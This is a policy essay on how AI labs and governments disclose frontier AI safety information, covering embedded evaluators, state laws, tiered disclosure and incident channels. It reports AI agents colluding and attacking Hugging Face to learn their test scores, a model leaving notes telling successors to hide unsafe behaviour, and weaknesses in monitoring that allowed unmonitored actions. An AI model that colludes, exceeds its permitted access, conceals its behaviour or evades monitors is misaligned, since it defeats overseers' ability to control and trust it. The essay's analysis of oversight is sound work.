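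Incident reports are much less flattering. In August 2026, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published accounts of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

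From the reports, other developers learned about a failure that their own systems might share, and regulators and the public learned how badly OpenAI's controls had worked. OpenAI had little chance of hiding the attack, because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely culprits. OpenAI may therefore have published partly to give its own account. But it could have disclosed far less, and it let outsiders investigate when it didn't have to.

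Publicity about an accident can lead to a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to write vaguer reports, unless it is required to disclose incidents.

### Letting evaluators inside

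The attack also changed what people wanted outside evaluators to examine. Evaluators had often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, also points out that some risks depend on a company's procedures. For example, a model may be dangerous because the company's monitoring doesn't cover everything the model does.

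Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title echoes the employees' letter. One was the attack, because he feared that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Amodei wanted companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, each company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

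The evaluators come first because they make it possible to check the other promises. They could examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them, and report incidents. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. A limit on log-perplexity would need the same kind of check, since otherwise companies would be judging their own compliance.

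Evaluators inside a company also make a form of tiered disclosure possible, because they can see secrets that would help attackers or rivals and publish their conclusions without revealing them.

Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, supported Amodei but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave the strongest models in internal deployment, which some laboratory staff later feared, and the public would see slower progress even if research had not slowed.

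OpenAI had already tried a limited version. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of unmonitored actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not verified this.

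According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received the evaluators' 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The article adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. A detailed list of weaknesses would have helped attackers, which was a good safety reason to keep most of the report private, but there was no comparable reason to stop the evaluators from saying that OpenAI had redacted something.

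Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR, an outside evaluator, access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators at Anthropic. At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR had reached the top level when the article was published.

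A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would place six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models were undermining the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR would study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, would mainly report to OpenAI's researchers but also publish some findings.

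The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Conversations with staff | Much as between colleagues | Mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, details of model architecture | Material that is technically infeasible to share, creates security risks or reveals intellectual property |
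| Publication | No company veto, but redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. Readers will then know that OpenAI has declined to confirm something, though not what the employee said.

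Critics thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and could not read Slack, where employees message one another. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

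Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly. He knew the arrangements unusually well, but OpenAI had recently fired him and two others who worked on safety, which gave him a personal reason to be critical.

OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for such evaluations, and that it expected the relationships to deepen. It said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors, but pointed out that OpenAI cited its commitments under the September White House accord rather than Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

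Even Anthropic's arrangement is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell noted that banks get larger, rotating teams with decades of practice. Six people might spend most of their time reading the documents an employee can see. They can still find serious problems, but if they find none, that is only weak evidence of safety.

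### Advertising and trade secrets

On the most cynical reading, warnings about AI are advertisements. A company that calls its model dangerous also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, and it may hope for rules that burden its smaller competitors. Alberto notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares, and he quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which charged that the plan aimed at "regulatory monopolies". Alberto himself took Amodei's concern at face value.

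The companies certainly had a commercial interest. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft S-1 by the time Amodei published his essay, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to accelerate its work. But an interest in making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false or insincere. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, written about an earlier essay, says that Amodei had argued for AI policy in the same way when OpenAI was clearly ahead. He would have had little reason to do so then if he had wanted only to protect Anthropic's lead.

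According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers may have added this as a precaution against investors who might later complain that Anthropic had moved too fast or too slowly. The statement may also describe the company's plans more accurately than the call does, since companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in an S-1.

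In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders could test this claim if the company published the release plans and dates it had before each decision.

The opposite suspicion is that companies use safety as an excuse to protect trade secrets. Anthropic acknowledges both motives, saying it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

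Anthropic's decision to keep details of model architecture even from METR is harder to explain by fear of public misuse, since METR would not publish them. Anthropic could reasonably worry that an evaluator might leak them to a foreign state, but Reuters reported that AI companies also feared evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Withholding these details from METR could matter for safety, because critics of Astra's reported "recurrent depth" were worried about this kind of detail.

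Companies can also publish a lot without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so stronger promises were possible.

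Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important actions, including pausing development. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has broken such a commitment. The study assessed written commitments, however, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

To tell the motives apart, one can ask how likely each kind of company would be to make a particular disclosure. Let $a$ be the chance that a candid company would publish something, and $b$ the chance that a company interested only in advertising would. For an observer who starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, publication makes the probability of candour

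$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose a candid company would announce that its model has a frightening new ability with probability $a=0.9$, and a less candid company would do so with probability $b=0.8$. The announcement raises the probability that the company is candid only from 50 to 53 per cent, because both kinds of company would want to make it. If the news is instead that an important safeguard failed, $a$ might be 0.5 and $b$ 0.1, and the announcement raises the probability to 83 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why the Hugging Face reports are better evidence of candour than the mathematics manuscripts.

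By this standard, OpenAI deserves some credit for other disclosures. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's earlier finding that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave notes advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The finding makes the model look clever but the company's control over it look poor. The standard is less informative when the company has no choice about disclosure, as when a victim has already reported an attack.

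A laboratory's promise to publish future results would be better evidence of its motives than any single release. OpenAI published its perplexity scores after a year of rapid improvement, when they made the company look strong. If it committed to publishing a score for every new model on a fixed test, readers would see the disappointing scores too. Evaluators could also reveal motives by counting redactions and sorting them by reason. This would show whether a company was mostly withholding attack methods or embarrassing results, without disclosing the redacted text.

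If the California lawsuit makes company records public, they could provide more direct evidence by showing what managers said when they decided to publish or withhold something. Anthropic's silence about its perplexity scores offers a simpler test. Securities law is a plausible reason for that silence until 14 December, but if the company still says nothing long after that date, competition or embarrassment will become a more likely explanation.

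## What governments should require, keep confidential and tell the public

While a laboratory can decide only what to reveal about its own work, a government can order every laboratory to disclose the same facts at the same time, so that none loses ground to a rival by being candid. A government can also classify information and agree with other governments on what to share.

But governments have a conflict of interest. Officials who see AI mainly through what Karnofsky called the competition frame may use companies' reports to help their own country race faster, and may keep bad news from voters who might want to slow down. New laws in California, New York and Illinois also leave out much of what the federal government does with AI, because their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

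### What the law required in December 2026

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI in December 2026, so the main duties came from three states. All three apply their strictest rules to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the text archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, because a model has, for example, helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

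A developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that only its own staff use, because the law counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. The developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the public cannot get them through a records request.

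New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version is closer to California's law than the original was, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's guide. Developers will send confidential summaries about internal use to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) also lets the new office add publication requirements, so the public could learn more without another law.

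Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits, starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor will check every year whether a developer has met its obligations, and may read unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. After the audit, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so a private auditor may know things that the officials enforcing the law do not.

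The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and give regulators technical documents on request. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission gained the power to demand information, test models and impose fines in August 2026, and sent information requests that month. Officials must protect trade secrets in the replies. The duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover a model used only by its own staff in California.

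| | What regulators receive | What the public receives | Coverage of internal deployment | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Risk framework, reports on released models, yearly incident statistics | Confidential summaries | In force |
| New York | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Much the same, and perhaps more if the new office requires it | Confidential summaries | Starts January 2027 |
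| Illinois | Much the same, plus redacted audits | Much the same, plus redacted audits | Confidential summaries, and audits of the developer's compliance | Registration from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| European Union | Incident reports, model reports, answers to information requests | Summary of training data | Uncertain for models never placed on the market | In force |

The states define critical safety incidents narrowly. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage. Thieves may not use the weights for months, so a regulator could learn of the theft only after someone had been hurt. If an attack by a company's own AI agents, like the one on Hugging Face, injured nobody and did less than a billion dollars of damage, it would count only if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

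Congress could override much of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that attempts to override state AI laws had so far relied on an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year ban on such state laws because three years is a very long time in AI.

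Fiefia had already met strong federal resistance to disclosure rules. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the measure.

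### What developers should report about internal models

These laws require some reporting on internal use but barely specify what a report should contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions for companies to answer about their models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and about their rules for staff. The questions cover any model that does important work on a company's AI research or infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. For example, a company would report how long its models work without a person steering them, and how much of its computing power for running models goes to internal use.

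Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think are useful to outsiders and place little burden on companies. Each company would say what worrying behaviour it looks for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. It would answer every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly.

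Some answers could do harm if they were public. If a company revealed that it had moved a lot of computing power to internal AI research, competitors might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a rough summary and giving the figures only to regulators or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements.

A company can usually explain how it trains models to behave well without helping anyone attack them. Publishing a detailed account of its monitoring system is riskier, because a criminal or a misaligned model could use it to avoid detection.

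Companies may also stop looking for problems if they have to publish whatever they find. This is a good reason to let evaluators keep some early findings confidential, but not to hide a serious danger that the company has failed to fix. A regulator could give companies a set period to fix problems and then require them to publish the findings.

The proposal's main weakness is that outsiders cannot confirm a report without seeing the systems it describes. Two recent exercises suggest that companies can give outsiders this access. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They also report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Both exercises depended on the companies'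 consent, but a government could create a legal right of access instead.

### The disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a more general, four-level scheme for deciding who sees what.

- At level 0, researchers publish their code, evaluation methods and overall results, along with their data where the law allows.
- At level 1, they publish the work but remove dangerous details, such as model weights or instructions for an attack.
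- At level 2, they share sensitive material only with vetted outsiders who agree to handle it responsibly.
- At level 3, they announce that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the danger has fallen.

Level 2 limits who sees the material and level 3 limits when they see it, so the levels aren't a simple scale from open to closed. A single project can use all four. Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Outsiders can then examine the evidence that a drug is safe without learning how to make it.

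Under Navaie's scheme, each restriction needs approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee must describe who might misuse the material, estimate how likely and harmful that would be, and consider whether a milder restriction would be enough. It also sets a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. A public log records the kind of material withheld and the names of the people who approved the restriction. Anyone can appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members must be new.

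This would make it harder to use safety as an excuse for hiding embarrassing results, though the lead researcher, who may be embarrassed by them, has a vote on the committee. The log can also reveal secrets. Georgy Flerov inferred a secret bomb project from a gap in the physics journals, and a rival could similarly learn from an entry about withheld attacks on power grids. An entry that mentioned only "cybersecurity tests" would reveal much less.

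Navaie designed the ladder for research papers, and it hasn't been tried on a company's internal models. But Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers offers some evidence that safety research needs more checking, since none of the papers cited an independent test of its central claim. The sample is tiny and one person coded all the papers, but a regulator should still be cautious about accepting a company's safety research as proof that a model is safe.

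### A dangerous new internal model

Suppose a company sends California its quarterly summary on 31 January. The next day, its staff discover that a new internal model can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. The law calls for written updates "as appropriate" but doesn't define the phrase, so the state might not hear about the model until the end of April.

The public might hear nothing. The company doesn't have to publish a report on the model because no customer has it, and discovering a dangerous ability doesn't count as a critical safety incident. By the end of April, the company could have been using the model for three months to help build its successor.

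A better law would require a company to tell a regulator within three days of finding that a model has crossed a defined danger threshold, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The table shows what each audience could then learn.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Vetted evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new ability | An internal model has crossed a cybersecurity threshold | Test results and the kinds of system at risk | Access to the model to repeat the tests |
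| Use inside the company | General tasks and the amount of human review | Specific tasks, staff with access and share of work reviewed | Activity logs and interviews with staff |
| Safeguards | General description and the evaluator's conclusions | Full safety case and known weaknesses | Access to the monitoring system to test it |
| Flaws in grid software | Details after repair | Names of the software makers that the company has warned | Details needed to check the results |
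| Weights and training method | Nothing | Nothing, except in an investigation that needs them | Use of the model, but no copy of it |

In Navaie's terms, the company would publish a short statement at level 0 and a redacted safety case at level 1. It would give the evaluator access at level 2, and release details of the software flaws at level 3 once grid operators had installed the fixes. It would tell the software makers about the flaws immediately.

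The public statement might come 30 days after the discovery, to give the evaluator time to test the safeguards and software makers time to start on repairs. It would still show rivals that the ability is possible, which might justify a longer delay if that would surprise them. The regulator should decide whether to extend the delay, because the company also benefits commercially from silence.

The regulator would need the power to act on what it learned. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the final law covers only releases, the company in the example could keep using its model to build the next one. The regulator should be able to restrict internal use too, at least until the evaluator has finished.

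### Classification, secrecy orders and export controls

Governments can also forbid disclosure. The American government classifies most secrets under an executive order that applies only to information it owns, produces or controls. The order covers research that a laboratory does for the Pentagon, but not ideas the laboratory's staff have on their own. The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception, since it covers nuclear weapons designs no matter who thinks of them. Congress would have to pass a similar law to classify private AI research.

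Invention secrecy orders can cover privately developed ideas, but only those in patent applications. An order usually lasts a year, though the government can renew it. A company that protects a training method as a trade secret doesn't file a patent application for it, so an order can't cover the method. The law is therefore least likely to cover the methods that frontier laboratories guard most closely.

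Export controls cover technical knowledge as well as goods. A company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, even inside the United States. But the rules generally exempt published information, so a company may be free to publish a method that it could not explain privately to a foreign employee without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

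The debate in late 2026 was mostly about hardware. Lau and colleagues describe a push in Congress to tighten limits on chip exports through the annual defence bill, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) suggests Congress might act before its new members take office. Limits on chips can slow a foreign rival without restricting what scientists publish. The plan in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* to have an authority check results before publication would go much further, because it would treat some ideas as controlled goods.

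There is a reasonable case for narrow classification, such as stopping a company from publishing a method that would let a small group build a model capable of designing biological weapons. But classification tends to cover the evidence of danger along with the dangerous method. Scientists without security clearance could no longer check the company's safety claims, and many of the best AI researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get clearance.

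Any law that keeps AI research secret should list the few kinds of technical detail it covers, and exclude safety findings, accidents and general descriptions of what models can do. AI methods lose their value faster than bomb designs, and a permanent restriction would soon protect little except the reputations of the people who kept the secret. Restrictions should therefore expire after a year or two unless an official gives new reasons to renew them.

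### Warning a rival government

According to Axios, after a summit between President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments may need to use it to share information that they keep from the public in both countries, at least for a while.

If American AI agents escaped from a test and began attacking Chinese banks, China's government might think the United States had attacked on purpose. The American government could immediately tell China that the attack was an accident and explain how to block the agents. If it published the same instructions, the agents might be able to read them, and criminals might use them to find the weaknesses the agents were exploiting.

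The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this kind of disclosure during the Cold War. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, but neither had to tell the other how its weapons worked.

An AI channel should have similar limits. Bostrom's work with Armstrong and Shulman suggests that rivals may race harder when they know more about each other's capabilities, so regular exchanges of test scores could do harm. But news of an accident can prevent retaliation and gives both sides a reason for caution. Some incidents also reveal a new capability, which a government might stay silent to hide. A government told that an attack was accidental would also have to decide whether to believe it, which is easier if the message includes logs from the failed system.

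A warning to China has already reached the main foreign rival, so keeping it secret from the public needs a separate justification. Once both governments have stopped an attack and repaired the weaknesses, the risk that China might find out is no longer a reason for the American government to hide the attack from Americans. A few members of Congress from both parties should see each message when officials send it. Within a fixed period, such as 90 days, the public should receive an account that omits only details that would still help an attacker.

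Otherwise the channel could leave a foreign government knowing more than most of Congress, as happened during the Manhattan Project. Two governments might also hide accidents together to protect their AI industries.

### Captured regulators, leaks and unverifiable claims

Regulators who receive secret reports may come to serve the companies that write them, because they rely on those companies for information and may hope to work for them later. Illinois forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer or to accept a fee that depends on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor every year and can switch to a more lenient one. The state could reduce the pressure on auditors to be lenient by assigning them itself. New York requires large developers to pay the regulator's running costs, but they cannot withhold the money if they dislike its decisions.

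Confidential reports can also be leaked or stolen, and each new recipient adds to that risk. But several regulators are harder for the industry to capture than one. Suppose each office independently has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year, and a 30 per cent chance of being too close to the industry to act on a warning. With four offices, the chance that at least one leaks is $1-0.98^4$, or about 8 per cent. The chance that all four ignore the warning is $0.3^4$, or less than 1 per cent.

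The real benefit is probably smaller, because the same lobbyists or president could pressure all four. But the calculation still supports Trahan's proposal to let stricter state laws survive, especially if regulators receive only summaries. Someone who stole a summary might learn what a model could do, but would still have to build it. Evaluators who need more dangerous material can read it on the company's premises, as Illinois allows.

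The strongest objection to tiered disclosure is that the public cannot check what it is not shown. A company may redact the important part of a report, and a regulator may wrongly assure people that the redacted part contains nothing alarming. All three states require a company that redacts a published document to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the original for five years. They also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

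The penalties are small, however. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue. Private citizens cannot sue under the law. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

Navaie suggests random audits and "hash manifests", which would make some deception easier to catch later. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A company could publish the hash of its full safety report on the day it sent the report to the regulator. If it released the report two years later, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had rewritten the document, though not that it had been accurate. The public could then compare what the company knew with what it had said at the time, provided that the law eventually made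 it release the report.
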